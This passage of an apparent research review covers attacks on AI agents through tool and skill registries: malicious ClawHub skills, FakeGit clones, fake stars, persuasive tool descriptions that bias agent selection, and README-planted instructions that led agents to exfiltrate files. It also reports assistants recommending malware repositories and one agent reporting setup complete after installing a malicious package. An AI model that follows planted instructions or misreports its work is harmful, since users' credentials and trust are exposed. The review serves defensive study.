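The malicious skills relied heavily on their names and documentation. Some had names a letter or two away from ClawHub's own, while others offered cryptocurrency trackers, video summaries or Google Workspace tools, often in dozens of near-identical versions with random endings on their names. Antiy found manuals of 500 to 700 lines, probably written by a language model, that listed a helper program as a prerequisite. On Windows this was a password-protected archive on GitHub, which automated scanners could not look inside. On a Mac, users had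 to paste a command into the terminal, and the command installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. An attacker needed only a GitHub account at least a week old to publish these skills.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that the ClawHavoc attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to rank above legitimate skills. It draws on Koi and Antiy, but neither company reports any inflation. The paper may have confused the campaign with O'Reilly's demonstration, which took place on the same registry at around the same time. The few available figures don't suggest much inflation either. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still online with 14,285 downloads in total, or about 238 each. By then, a simple script had added 4,000 downloads to a single skill. Some attackers may have inflated their counts unnoticed, but there is no direct evidence that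 they did.

It is also unclear how often these skills deceived an agent. The installation steps are mostly written for a person, who has to download an archive or paste a command. Koi's report, written in the voice of a researcher's own OpenClaw agent, warns that agents readily follow such instructions too, but neither Koi nor Antiy describes a case of this happening.

ClawHub then started scanning skills for malware. But Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that the registry had failed to block between February and May 2026. The attackers had made one of them larger than the scanners' size limits allowed.

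### Stars and installs on other skill sites

A skill can also gain many stars without anyone faking them. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security submitted their own skill to a GitHub collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. GitHub counts stars for a whole repository, so the new skill appeared with all 36,000. The researchers then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, and it reportedly reached 26,000 agents (The Next Web, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

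The scanners found nothing because the skill's files contained nothing malicious. The files contained instructions for the agent to install another program by following steps on an outside website, which the researchers controlled. Li and colleagues explain that the researchers added the harmful instructions to the website only after the skill had passed review. The stars and the clean scan were real, but neither applied to the instructions the agent eventually read there.

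Attackers used a similar delay on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel. They copied real skills under slightly different names and left them harmless while installs grew. Later they added instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud passwords and access tokens and send them out, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports.

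Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the account behind these skills had no visible GitHub activity before 2 July 2026, yet its skills were on the registry's trending list by 11 July. When Zenity's researchers noticed the skills, their combined install count was above 1.7 million. Zenity stresses that this is a total of installs, not of separate victims. Unknown publishers rarely attract so many users so quickly, so some of the installs may well be fake. The attacker also uploaded two packages to PyPI in July. Defenders spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour.

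### FakeGit

FakeGit was already well under way when its operators began faking AI tools. Of the roughly 7,600 malicious repositories that Island confirmed, about 1,400 were related to AI, and more than 800 of those posed as skills or MCP servers. The operators created nearly 300 of the AI-related repositories in April 2026 alone. FakeGit spreads SmartLoader and StealC, as the Oura clone did, so the clone may have been an early part of this operation.

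Most of the fake tools were advertised for workplace use, as ways to connect an agent to the data platform Databricks, to Gmail, or to systems that companies use to build and run software. A person who installs such a tool expects to give it access to sensitive systems, but the malware didn't need that access because it infected the computer as soon as someone ran it.

One repository advertised an MCP server with 263 tools for Databricks. Its download button led to an archive of three files: a short launcher, a renamed program for running Lua code, and a text file containing the malware. The archive contained no server, and an agent that listed its contents would have had good reason not to recommend it. In another case, the attackers copied an established developer's profile and used a username that differed from the developer's by one character.

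The fake signals were often modest. FakeGit's copy of awesome-claude-skills, a popular collection of skills for Claude, had 63 stars and 18 forks, while the original has more than 67,000 stars and 7,600 forks. The difference is obvious side by side, but 63 stars may look respectable to a person or an agent that finds only the copy. At ten cents a star, matching the original's star count would have cost the attackers about $6,700, and such a sudden rise would have been easy to notice.

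FakeGit repositories also appeared in public catalogues such as LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market, where Island found more than 600 listings for them. Some repositories may have had several listings, so the number of repositories could be lower. Island couldn't tell whether the catalogues had collected each listing themselves or someone had submitted it.

Some catalogues copied the attacker's README along with the name. Glama's page for a fake Gmail server described it as a way to manage company email and repeated the README's installation instructions, including a direct link to the malicious archive. A user who avoided unfamiliar GitHub accounts and went to a catalogue instead would have found the same link, as would an agent that checked the repository against the catalogue. Because the archive was on GitHub, GitHub could disable every copy of the link by deleting the repository. If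 the README had linked to the attackers' own server, the copied links would have kept working after the repository was gone.

Nobody has published the number of computers FakeGit infected. Its 14 million recorded downloads can include those made by scanners and scripts, and the Windows package infects a computer only if someone unpacks it and starts the launcher. The total number of downloads is higher, however, because thousands of FakeGit repositories kept the archive among their source files, where GitHub publishes no download count.

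### Island's trials of AI assistants

Island tested whether AI assistants would find these repositories without being given a link, a danger it calls AgentBaiting. It asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and give installation instructions. Claude Code searched the web, followed the results through a catalogue of MCP servers and GitHub, and opened two matching repositories, a legitimate one and one that belonged to FakeGit.

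Claude Code recommended the honest repository, but it also offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated the installation steps from its README. The steps were to download a Windows program from the releases page, run it, follow the setup wizard and click past any Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude Code looked at the malicious repository more closely, recognised its contents as suspicious and refused to recommend it.

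Island asked Gemini for a link to a free MCP server for Walmart. Gemini's first recommendation was a FakeGit repository, which it described as completely free and open source. Given the same request, ChatGPT listed three options and named the same malicious repository as the best place to start. Island had confirmed that the repository's archive contained SmartLoader.

Island does not say how many times it ran each request or how often each assistant made a mistake, so its trials can't be used to calculate a failure rate or compare the three products fairly. Island also knew which repositories were malicious and could choose requests that matched them. A request for a more common tool might have returned so many legitimate projects that the fakes would have gone unseen. No assistant installed the malware itself in the runs Island describes. The user would still have had to download and open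 the archive, although an agent with permission to run commands could have done both.

The Walmart repository had only five stars, so Gemini and ChatGPT probably didn't choose it for its popularity. It had the right name and a README that described what the user wanted, and there may have been few other Walmart servers. The attackers behind SolanaApis had benefited from a similar gap, because they documented a service that Pump.fun didn't offer.

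## Do agents give weight to popularity and persuasive descriptions?

The fake Walmart server that Gemini and ChatGPT recommended had five stars. The fake email skill that an OpenClaw agent picked had the most downloads in its category. These cases show that agents can choose badly, but they rarely show why. Experiments can test what influences an agent's choice by changing one thing about a tool and keeping the rest the same.

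Reputation can influence an agent in three ways. The model may have learned in training that certain libraries or websites are the usual choice. A search engine or registry may list a popular project first. Or the agent may read a star count or some praise on a page and take it into account.

Researchers have tested parts of all three routes, but the evidence on popularity counts is indirect. Nobody appears to have published the most obvious experiment, in which an agent chooses between repositories that differ only in the stars, forks or downloads a platform displays. Shen and colleagues, who found no effect of bought stars on human developers, called for such a test of coding agents in March 2026.

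### What the model learned in training

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the libraries in the reference solutions. The models answered without searching the web, so their choices had to come from training. All eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib more than any other libraries. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't use it. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which might have pushed them towards familiar ones, but other wordings gave similar results.

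The researchers also note that each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. This is weak evidence that the models favor a narrow set of libraries, because the reference solutions used only 34.

In a second test, the models wrote the first code for five new projects, 100 times each. Almost every response to the database project used the SQLAlchemy library. The models also favoured established libraries over rivals whose GitHub stars were growing quickly. Bought stars are unlikely to change these preferences, at least in the short term, because they can't alter what a finished model has already learned. An attacker would have to influence the training data for a later model, where code and tutorials that use the library would probably matter more than its star count.

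A preference for established libraries usually protects users, since NumPy is a safer choice than an unknown package that imitates it, but it doesn't help when a task has no established tool. The eight models are old, and current agents often search before they choose. Asking a model what it would recommend may not help much, because the libraries that these models recommended in prose often differed from the ones they used in code.

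Models can also learn to prefer particular websites. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and scientific papers. They compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list of results so every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured Walmart, ten favoured Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia.

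These preferences could outweigh quality. The researchers paired an item from a preferred site with an item from an avoided site that met one more requirement than the first. When an agent selected only one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. When the better item came from the preferred site, agents almost never chose the worse one. Relabelling an item with a preferred source also made agents choose it more often, although its title and content stayed the same.

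Song and colleagues produced such a preference through training. They showed a model pairs of answers and rewarded it for preferring the better one. When the better answer came from one source more often, the model learned to favour that source. Balancing the pairs reduced the preference.

A model could learn that good code usually comes from GitHub, and therefore trust a GitHub page more than a small developer's own site. Nobody has tested this. Such a preference would not help an agent tell an honest repository from a fake one, because both are on GitHub. The FakeGit attackers would have benefited from it by opening GitHub accounts.

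### What search puts first

An agent can ignore star counts and still favour a popular project because it is listed first. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini had to call one of two tools. When the descriptions were identical, a tool was about 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when it was listed second.

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports a similar pattern in five models. When two tools in an order-placing task differed only in their names, the models picked the first one at least 92% of the time. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually picked the second tool in Wang's exploratory trials and the first in those by Li and colleagues. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model, and an attacker can't assume that agents will always favour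 the first tool.

Order matters much less when the tools differ in a way that affects the task. Li and colleagues offered the models two email tools, only one of which could send a copy to a second person. When the user asked for a copy to be sent, all five models chose the right tool every time, even when it came second.

The bias should therefore be most dangerous when an agent has to choose between near-identical options, as it does when an attacker clones a project. The clone can have the same name, description and README as the original, so the agent has little except position to tell them apart. Clones have appeared above their originals in some search results. None of these experiments used cloned repositories, but an agent that compared only the search results would face much the same choice as Wang's models.

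Fake popularity can also raise a project's position in the results, as Silverfort's fake downloads did on ClawHub. Those downloads could have influenced the agent through the order of the results, the score it cited, or both. The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. Wang and Li and colleagues mostly showed the models two to five tools side by side and recorded a single choice, whereas an agent that searches the web can open several pages before it decides.

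### Claims of popularity

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing star-count experiment. The researchers took 258 requests from a standard benchmark and gave the model two copies of the tool needed for each. They added a sentence to one copy's description and ran every request with the copies in both orders. In one version of the test, the added sentence was a claim that the tool had a certain number of GitHub stars.

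The table shows how many times each model correctly used the edited tool for every correct use of the original. A value of 1 means the sentence made no difference.

| Claim added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 GitHub stars | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Over 10,000 GitHub stars | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Over 100,000 GitHub stars | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Over 100,000 users | 1.29 | 1.01 |
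| Developed by Google | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Most effective tool, to be used whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |

The star claim had a small effect on GPT-4.1 and none on Qwen. Claiming a hundred times as many stars did not increase the effect on GPT-4.1, which suggests that it reacted to the mention of stars rather than the number. A claim of active maintenance, which costs nothing to make, had a far larger effect.

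In a larger comparison of ten models, the claim of 100,000 users had a much stronger effect on another model, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. It correctly used the tool with the claim in 59% of cases and the original tool in 27%.

Wang tested a vaguer claim, that a tool was popular among developers. The claim raised selection by 18 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 16 for GPT-5.4-mini. In exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly reacted to it. In a final check on three held-back subject areas, no single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect, but the check was too small to detect a modest one.

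In all of these tests, the claim was part of the tool's own description. A model should discount what sellers say about their own tools, but it might give more weight to a number that GitHub itself displays. The results therefore can't rule out a larger effect from star counts shown on GitHub.

Shopping agents offer a partial comparison because they often see ratings that a platform displays. Wang cites an experiment by Cherep and colleagues (2026) in which ratings, prices and nudges changed the choices of web-shopping agents. In Wang's own exploratory trials, selection of the more heavily promoted tool fell by 13 to 42 points across five models when a label gave it three stars and described it as a commercial partner. The middling score, the commercial tie or both may have caused the drop.

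A coding agent may have less need of other people's ratings than a shopping agent, because it can open the files, whereas a shopping agent can't inspect a hotel. The agents in Song and colleagues' study also relied less on an item's source when the researchers gave them information missing from the search results, and a coding agent could often find such information for itself. But a poor choice of software can do more harm than a poor choice of hotel, because it can expose every password on a computer, so even a small effect of fake stars would matter.

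The missing experiment would not be hard to build. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a simulated market in which assistant agents order food from restaurants' agents, and its planned manipulation tests included fake credentials. Researchers could fill a similar market with harmless test repositories and assign the displayed stars at random. Models would make the decisions, so nobody would have to mislead real developers, as Shen and colleagues note.

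### Persuasive descriptions

Praise has a stronger effect than star claims, especially when several forms are combined. When Wang combined a superlative, a claim of popularity, an appeal to authority and a promise of good results, selection of a tool rose from 53% to 96% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% for GPT-5.4-mini. In the held-back subject areas, the increase was still more than 30 percentage points. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, did only about as well as a single superlative. Wang describes these results as provisional because independent raters had not finished checking the phrases.

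Attackers can also use a language model to write tool descriptions. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a model repeatedly rewrite a tool's name and description based on how often an agent selected the tool, for up to ten rounds. The agent always had five suitable tools, so without a preference it would have chosen each about 20% of the time. After the rewriting, the average share rose to 82% for DeepSeek, 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 34% for Llama 3.1. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best round for each tool.

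On five of the six models, a fixed paragraph of praise and claims about users and maintenance beat the descriptions rewritten through the elaborate search. An attacker can therefore often use an ordinary advertisement, without access to an agent's selection statistics.

Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, went further by testing tools that did harm once an agent called them. Their method also changed the tool's parameters, the inputs it takes. The attack succeeded 81% to 95% of the time across ten simulated workplaces and four models. The malicious tools collected personal details from a fictional user's profile, although the agents' instructions marked those details as private. The agents still completed their original tasks almost as well, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong.

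In Wang's main tests, the models never picked a tool that didn't support the country or language the user needed, even when it was praised. They did worse with numerical limits. When a tool's limit was too small for the task, such as a maximum of five search results for a request that needed 15, praise raised GPT-5.4-nano's wrong choices from 16% to 51%.

Wang then tested a remedy on the registry's side, in which the listing showed the limits in separate fields rather than in the seller's prose and left out the praise. This raised the share of correct choices on numerical limits from 49% to 88% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 89% to 100% for GPT-5.4-mini. Most of GPT-5.4-nano's gain came from the fields, while all of GPT-5.4-mini's came from removing the praise. A warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners clearly changed the behaviour of only one of five models.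 Wang therefore recommends that registries use such fields, keep sales text away from agents and vary the order of the results.

This would help against boasting but much less against copying, because an attacker who clones an honest tool can fill in every field with the original's values. The registry would have to check that the program behind the listing has those features, which Wang did not test.

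### A match with the request

An agent can choose a tool simply because it appears to do what the user asked for. Li and colleagues changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and found that its parameters had the largest and most consistent effect on whether models chose it. When the recipient field in one of two email tools was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time, probably because the name suggested that it needed an identifier rather than an email address. Tool names rarely mattered. Someone who copies a well-designed MCP server also copies its parameters, and so gets this advantage without having to write a persuasive description.

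When an agent chooses among MCP servers already connected to it, it sees each server's name and each tool's name, description and parameters. It doesn't see the repository's star count unless someone has written it into one of these fields. Star counts can therefore matter mainly when the agent is looking for a server to install. Most selection experiments start with the tools already available, so their percentages don't measure how often an agent would install malware.

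*Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user has already installed the attacker's skill alongside its competitors and copied a ready-made prompt that the attacker published. The researchers used matching wording and technical details in the prompt and the skill's description, but never told the agent which skill to use. Across eight models, the average share of requests that went to the attacker's skill rose from 15.2% to 63.5%.

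Human reviewers blocked these texts in only 2.9% of their judgements, compared with 91.4% for texts that openly told the agent which skill to choose. The low rate is understandable because neither the prompt nor the description looks suspicious alone. However, the attack is harder to carry out because the user must copy the attacker's prompt, and the researchers did not test what a malicious skill would do once the agent had selected it.

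Attackers who don't control the prompt can sometimes still get a close match by guessing what people will ask for, as with the fake Solana interface and the Walmart server with five stars. They don't need high counts when few rivals match the request, because the agent has nothing more popular to prefer. Buying stars would make more sense for an attacker who imitates a common type of tool, because the agent then has many suitable projects to compare.

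### Instructions in READMEs and linked files

Once an agent has chosen a repository, it often follows the README to install the software. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, collected 500 READMEs from real GitHub projects and added instructions to send a private file elsewhere. When they asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 to set up the software, it sent the file in up to 85% of trials. The instructions worked almost equally well at the beginning, middle and end of a README, and direct commands worked better than suggestions.

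These additions are a form of prompt injection, since sending the file had nothing to do with what the user wanted. The experiment is also relevant to faked projects, whose READMEs contain harmful installation steps, because in both cases the agent has to notice that an instruction in a plausible manual is dangerous.

The researchers also moved the instructions out of the README and into files the agent could reach only by following links. The agent obeyed more often when the instructions were one or two links away than when they were in the README itself. Beyond two links, it gradually obeyed less often.

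The agent followed an instruction to upload the file in six out of seven trials when the text was in the README, in all seven when it was one or two links away, and in three out of seven when it was four or five links away. The initial rise is only one trial. It may be real, since larger samples of 200 READMEs showed the same overall pattern, but it is safer to conclude that one or two links offered no protection.

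Kao and colleagues believe that a link makes the agent less cautious and that longer chains make it more cautious. A simpler explanation for the later decline is that each extra link gives the agent another chance to stop or get lost. Kao and colleagues also suggest limiting agents to one level of links, but their results show that one level is enough for the attack to work.

This matters for repositories that link to one another. An attacker can keep one repository clean and put the harmful steps in a second one, and an agent that inspects only the first may follow the link without checking the second. The experiment did not test whether the linked page's reputation made a difference. All the READMEs came from projects with at least ten stars, and the researchers did not vary the star count.

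Claude Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, so its failure rate is a poor estimate for current agents, but other models had the same weakness. In a simulation with four of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini, the model called a function that would have leaked data in between 46% and 79% of trials. Another agent, OpenDevin, issued the correct command to send the file, and the transfer failed only because the agent's isolated environment blocked outgoing connections.

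Fifteen people who reviewed the altered READMEs also missed the harmful instructions, but the researchers had asked them to improve the text's clarity and had not mentioned security. Someone about to run the commands might have read them more carefully.

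## Do coding agents check where software comes from before installing it?

Agents could protect their users by checking who made a piece of software before following its README's installation steps, but they rarely do this unprompted. Shan ran 1,920 trials in August and September 2026, and in only nine did the agent open a file with evidence of the project's origin before deciding whether to install it. No agent ran a command to verify that evidence. In other experiments, agents noticed some warning signs, especially misspelled package names, and checked much more when told what to look for.

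### Six projects, nine copies of each

Shan tested four kinds of evidence that careful maintainers publish. A signed release lets anyone with the maintainers' public key confirm that the maintainers produced the file. A build attestation is a signed record of the source code and build system used to produce the file. A software bill of materials lists the software's components, and a channel declaration lists the project's official accounts and websites.

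Shan planned the whole procedure and deposited the plan eight days before the first trial. Shan ranked 87 supercomputing and quantum-computing projects at random and took the first three of each kind that passed a set of screening rules. The only change to the plan was replacing a model that had produced no usable output in the pilot.

Shan then made nine copies of each project:

- one unchanged copy
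- four copies with one valid kind of evidence each
- two copies with a signature or attestation from an identity that the project's files did not declare, as in a forged release
- one copy with all four kinds of evidence
- one copy whose own descriptive files contradicted each other, for example about who the author was

In each trial, an agent received one copy in an isolated container without internet access and had to install it. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, a small model that ran on Shan's computer. Each model ran in two harnesses, one of which asked for approval before every command. Shan tried every combination three times with the commercial models and ten times with Qwen, and ran twice as many trials on unchanged copies. That gave 360 trials for each commercial model and 1,200 for Qwen.

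Shan scored the trials from the containers' logs and ignored what the agents said they had done. A trial counted as positive if the agent opened any of the evidence before it installed the project, refused to install it, or ran out of time. Opening the README did not count. This is a low bar, because a reader can't learn anything from a signature file until a program checks it against a key.

### What the agents opened

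Of the 1,344 trials in which Shan had added evidence, eight (0.6%) were positive. The only other positive trial involved a copy with contradictory files. None of the 384 trials on unchanged copies was positive, but those copies lacked the added files, so the agents had almost nothing to open. The planned statistical test found no effect of adding evidence (p = 0.50).

Attestations accounted for four positive trials, channel declarations for two, and the bill of materials and the wrongly signed release for one each. The copies with all four kinds of evidence produced no positive trials. These numbers are too small to show that agents prefer one kind of evidence. No agent ran the command that checks whether a signature is valid, so none could have told a valid signature from a wrong one.

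Sonnet 5 was the only agent that opened any evidence, and it did so in nine trials, about 3% of its trials that offered any. The overall rate of 0.5% is a poor guide to commercial agents because Qwen supplied almost two-thirds of all trials and usually finished in two turns, too few to explore a project. Sonnet never refused to install the software after opening evidence. It installed the software in six of the nine trials, and in the other three it ran out of turns or produced unreadable output first.

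Seven of the eight positive trials with added evidence also came from a single project, faasm. It was the only one of the six projects without the usual Python packaging files, and Shan suggests this may have changed how agents explored it. Sonnet may have been looking for a way to install faasm when it found the evidence.

Shan also ran a smaller test on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6. One of the 194 completed trials, with Kimi, was positive. Shan concludes that paying more for a model does not ensure verification, since Fable cost about a dollar per trial and opened nothing, while Sonnet cost ten cents.

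The extra test makes routine checking by these models unlikely, but it cannot show that Fable checks less often than Sonnet. It used only unchanged copies and copies with all four kinds of evidence, and Sonnet had also opened nothing in its 108 trials on those copies. Fable completed only 50 of its 72 trials before the study reached its $100 spending limit, and its average costs imply that only about 21 of those 50 offered any evidence to open. Fable opened none, but with so few trials, its true rate of checking could still be as high as 15%. Fable did refuse to install more often, in six of 50 trials compared with Sonnet's four of 360.

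Shan's agents were each told what to install, so they didn't have to choose between rival projects. The software was already on the computer, which could suggest that the user had decided to trust it. The agents had no internet access, so they could not compare the copy with the original repository or look up a signature in a public log. An agent that finds a project through a web search has more reason to be suspicious and more ways to check where it came from.

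Agents may also have learned that projects rarely publish such evidence. Of 30 real projects Shan examined in the same fields, two published signed releases, one published an attestation, and none published a bill of materials. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have come out since those in Shan's main test.

### Misspelled names and unfamiliar servers

Agents that skip the maintainers' evidence might still notice that something is wrong. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested this in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, using twelve kinds of attack on nine harness-model combinations, drawn from four harnesses and seven models. Without mentioning security, they asked each agent to read a project's files, install everything the project needed and confirm that it worked. The projects contained ordinary Python code, but the attackers' changes to the documentation, dependency lists or other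 files directed agents to the wrong package, an untrustworthy server or a vulnerable version.

Bagmar and Saraf counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything harmful. A later warning did not count, because a malicious package can run its code during installation. The table gives the percentage of runs in which agents caught each attack. It has 13 rows because the researchers tested one attack with two servers.

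| Attack | All nine combinations | Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Opus 4.8 in Copilot CLI | Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Near-identical spelling, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core" | 80 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 83 |
| Misspelling in a dependency file | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misspelling with a plausible excuse | 87 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
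| README and dependency file give different names | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 377 misspelled names in one list | 49 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Company server that also offers a fake update of a public package | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Untrusted package server on the same computer | 19 | 100 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Untrusted package server on an outside website | 33 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Untrusted server hidden in a dependency list | 28 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
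| Build file that redirects downloads to an untrusted server | 33 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Version with a known security flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error message that recommends an unrelated package | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Agents were good at catching wrong package names but poor at catching wrong sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because models have read many security warnings about misspelled packages, whereas companies routinely add their own package servers for legitimate reasons. A model can also recognise a misspelling of NumPy from memory, but it has to investigate an unfamiliar server.

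The ability to spot lookalike names may not help much against faked repositories. A model has probably never seen the username of someone like Ines Moravec, the developer of the imaginary Tallywell server, so it has nothing to compare a lookalike account with. The results for untrusted servers are more relevant, because FakeGit's READMEs also sent readers to malicious downloads. But none of the twelve attacks used a cloned repository or bought stars.

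Some agents can investigate a source well. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 downloaded a suspicious package without installing it, unpacked it, found code that collected passwords and access keys from the computer's settings, and refused to continue. In one of its failed runs on the same attack, Sonnet 4.6 never opened the package and reported that the setup was complete.

Some agents avoided the fake update because they had split the installation into several commands to prevent version conflicts, not because they suspected it. Opus often recognised the vulnerable versions only after installing them, naming the flaw in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI.

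Bagmar and Saraf repeated some of the attacks with JavaScript and Rust packages, using Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Only Opus refused an untrusted server before installation, and only when the server was on an outside website. The researchers did not test people, so their results cannot show whether agents are more careless than developers.

### What the harness and approval step change

The same model can behave very differently in another harness, and neither Claude Code nor Copilot CLI is safer against every attack. Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted server on the same computer in all ten Claude Code runs, but in only nine of 30 runs in a larger follow-up with Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 missed the outside website in all ten Claude Code runs but caught it in all ten Copilot CLI runs.

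Bagmar and Saraf attribute Copilot CLI's advantage to built-in instructions that warn the model about untrusted domains. They attribute Claude Code's advantage to its approval step, which they think lets the model reconsider before a command runs. The second explanation is doubtful, because the tests ran with no one present to approve commands. The experiment shows that the harness matters, but it can't isolate which part is responsible, because the two harnesses also give the model different instructions.

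Shan tested the approval step more directly and found no benefit. Agents opened evidence in three of 960 trials when they had to ask for approval and in six of 960 when they did not. A script granted all 4,498 requests, so the comparison shows only the effect of having to ask. A user who approves everything adds no more protection than that script. In O'Reilly's ClawHub demonstration, a person approved the command that ran his backdoor.

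An approval step can prevent much of the harm if the reviewer sometimes refuses. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran one model, GLM-5.2, in six harnesses. The model was given two coding tasks in projects whose documentation presented harmful actions as routine steps, such as uploading access tokens or running a downloaded program that deleted backups. With automatic approval, 95.6% of the harmful effects the study checked for occurred. When a second model reviewed the permission requests, the figure fell to 29.2%.

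Review reduced the harmful effects to zero in Qwen Code and 3.3% in Gemini CLI, but only to 81.7% in Codex CLI. A likely reason for the difference is that a reviewer can block only the actions for which the harness requests permission. Review also interfered with legitimate work, lowering the share of task requirements the agents met from 95.4% to 77.1% overall and from 94.6% to 50% in Qwen Code.

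Filtering for prompt injection helped much less. Zhu and colleagues could compare results with the filter on and off in only one harness, gptme, where the filter reduced the rate of harmful effects from 26.7% to 23.3%. An attack written as ordinary documentation, like a faked README, can get past a filter that looks for known malicious patterns.

### Telling agents to check

Agents catch more attacks when their instructions mention the right danger. Bagmar and Saraf gave three Codex models increasingly specific warnings about an untrusted server hidden in a dependency list. The models caught it in none of 15 runs without a warning, 33% with a general reminder to be careful about security, 87% when told to verify package names and sources, and 93% when told the exact kind of setting to look for. The same models had caught the attack in nine of 30 runs in the main experiment, so their detection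 rate without a warning is probably above zero, but the improvement is still large.

None of these warnings helped with vulnerable versions. When the researchers instead told Sonnet 4.6 to check every version for known flaws, it refused a vulnerable package in all ten runs, up from two. Sonnet also installed a malicious package in all ten runs. It found the problem every time the user asked for a quick security review afterwards, but by then it was too late to prevent harm. A user who asks for that review before installation could avoid many attacks, as long as the request covers the type of danger involved.

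Telling a model to choose safe library versions helps less when it lacks the information to identify them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, had ten models write Python code and name the version of each library. Depending on the model, at least one named version had a known flaw in 37% to 56% of the tasks. Telling the models to avoid such versions lowered these rates by at most 2.2 percentage points, and for some models the rate rose. When the researchers supplied safer versions from a vulnerability database, the range fell to 11% to 28%. The models in this test only wrote code, so the results reflect what they remember more than what an agent could look up.

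A harness can also check packages for the agent. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a tool that checks every dependency an agent declares against the official registry and blocks outdated or nonexistent packages. Without the tool, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, they corrected 93% and 96% of such runs, respectively.

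DeepSeek sometimes treated the tool's warnings as a possible prompt injection, because its harness did not identify their source and the recommended versions were newer than its training data. Opus accepted the same advice, because Claude Code instructs it to treat such messages as coming from the user.

Opus also looked up some versions without being asked, consulting the official registry for Java packages in 24 of 30 runs before it wrote the dependency file. Newer agents may therefore check facts that help them complete a task while still ignoring who published the software.

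YUL does not check who published a package either. An attacker's package passes if it exists and the agent requests its latest version. Requiring the latest version could also spread a compromised update faster. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a Python package, in which malicious versions got more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours.

Bagmar and Saraf's own tool also checks package names and servers, and blocks suspicious installation commands before they run. It caught ten of the eleven attacks they tested and wrongly flagged only five of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. But they designed it for those attacks, and it covers only one family of installation commands, so it would miss a README instruction to download and open a ZIP archive.

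None of these experiments gave an agent a tool for verifying signatures or attestations, which Shan names as the next thing to test. That test should include clones that their owners have signed correctly, because a tool that checks only whether a signature is valid would approve them. The agent would also need a trustworthy way to learn whose signature to expect.

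## How are fake stars detected, and how many are there?

GitHub records little about a star beyond which account gave it, to which repository and when, so researchers look for patterns across many stars that real users would rarely produce. In the largest search so far, He and colleagues built a program called StarScout and ran it on GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. It marked about six million of 326 million stars as suspicious, and 3.81 million of those belonged to what looked like organised campaigns.

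### Earlier detectors

Du and colleagues created a repository that held only a few script files, bought 1,023 stars and forks for it from promotion services, and traced the accounts that delivered them. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard program for sorting cases into two classes, on the histories of these accounts and of reputable ones. The histories covered 14 kinds of public activity, such as starring, forking, uploading code and commenting.

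The classifier scored 99.1% on accounts whose status the researchers already knew. They then applied it to accounts active between 2015 and 2019 and found 63,872 suspected promotion accounts, most of which GitHub had not banned. They estimated that the people behind these accounts earned $4.37 million in 2019.

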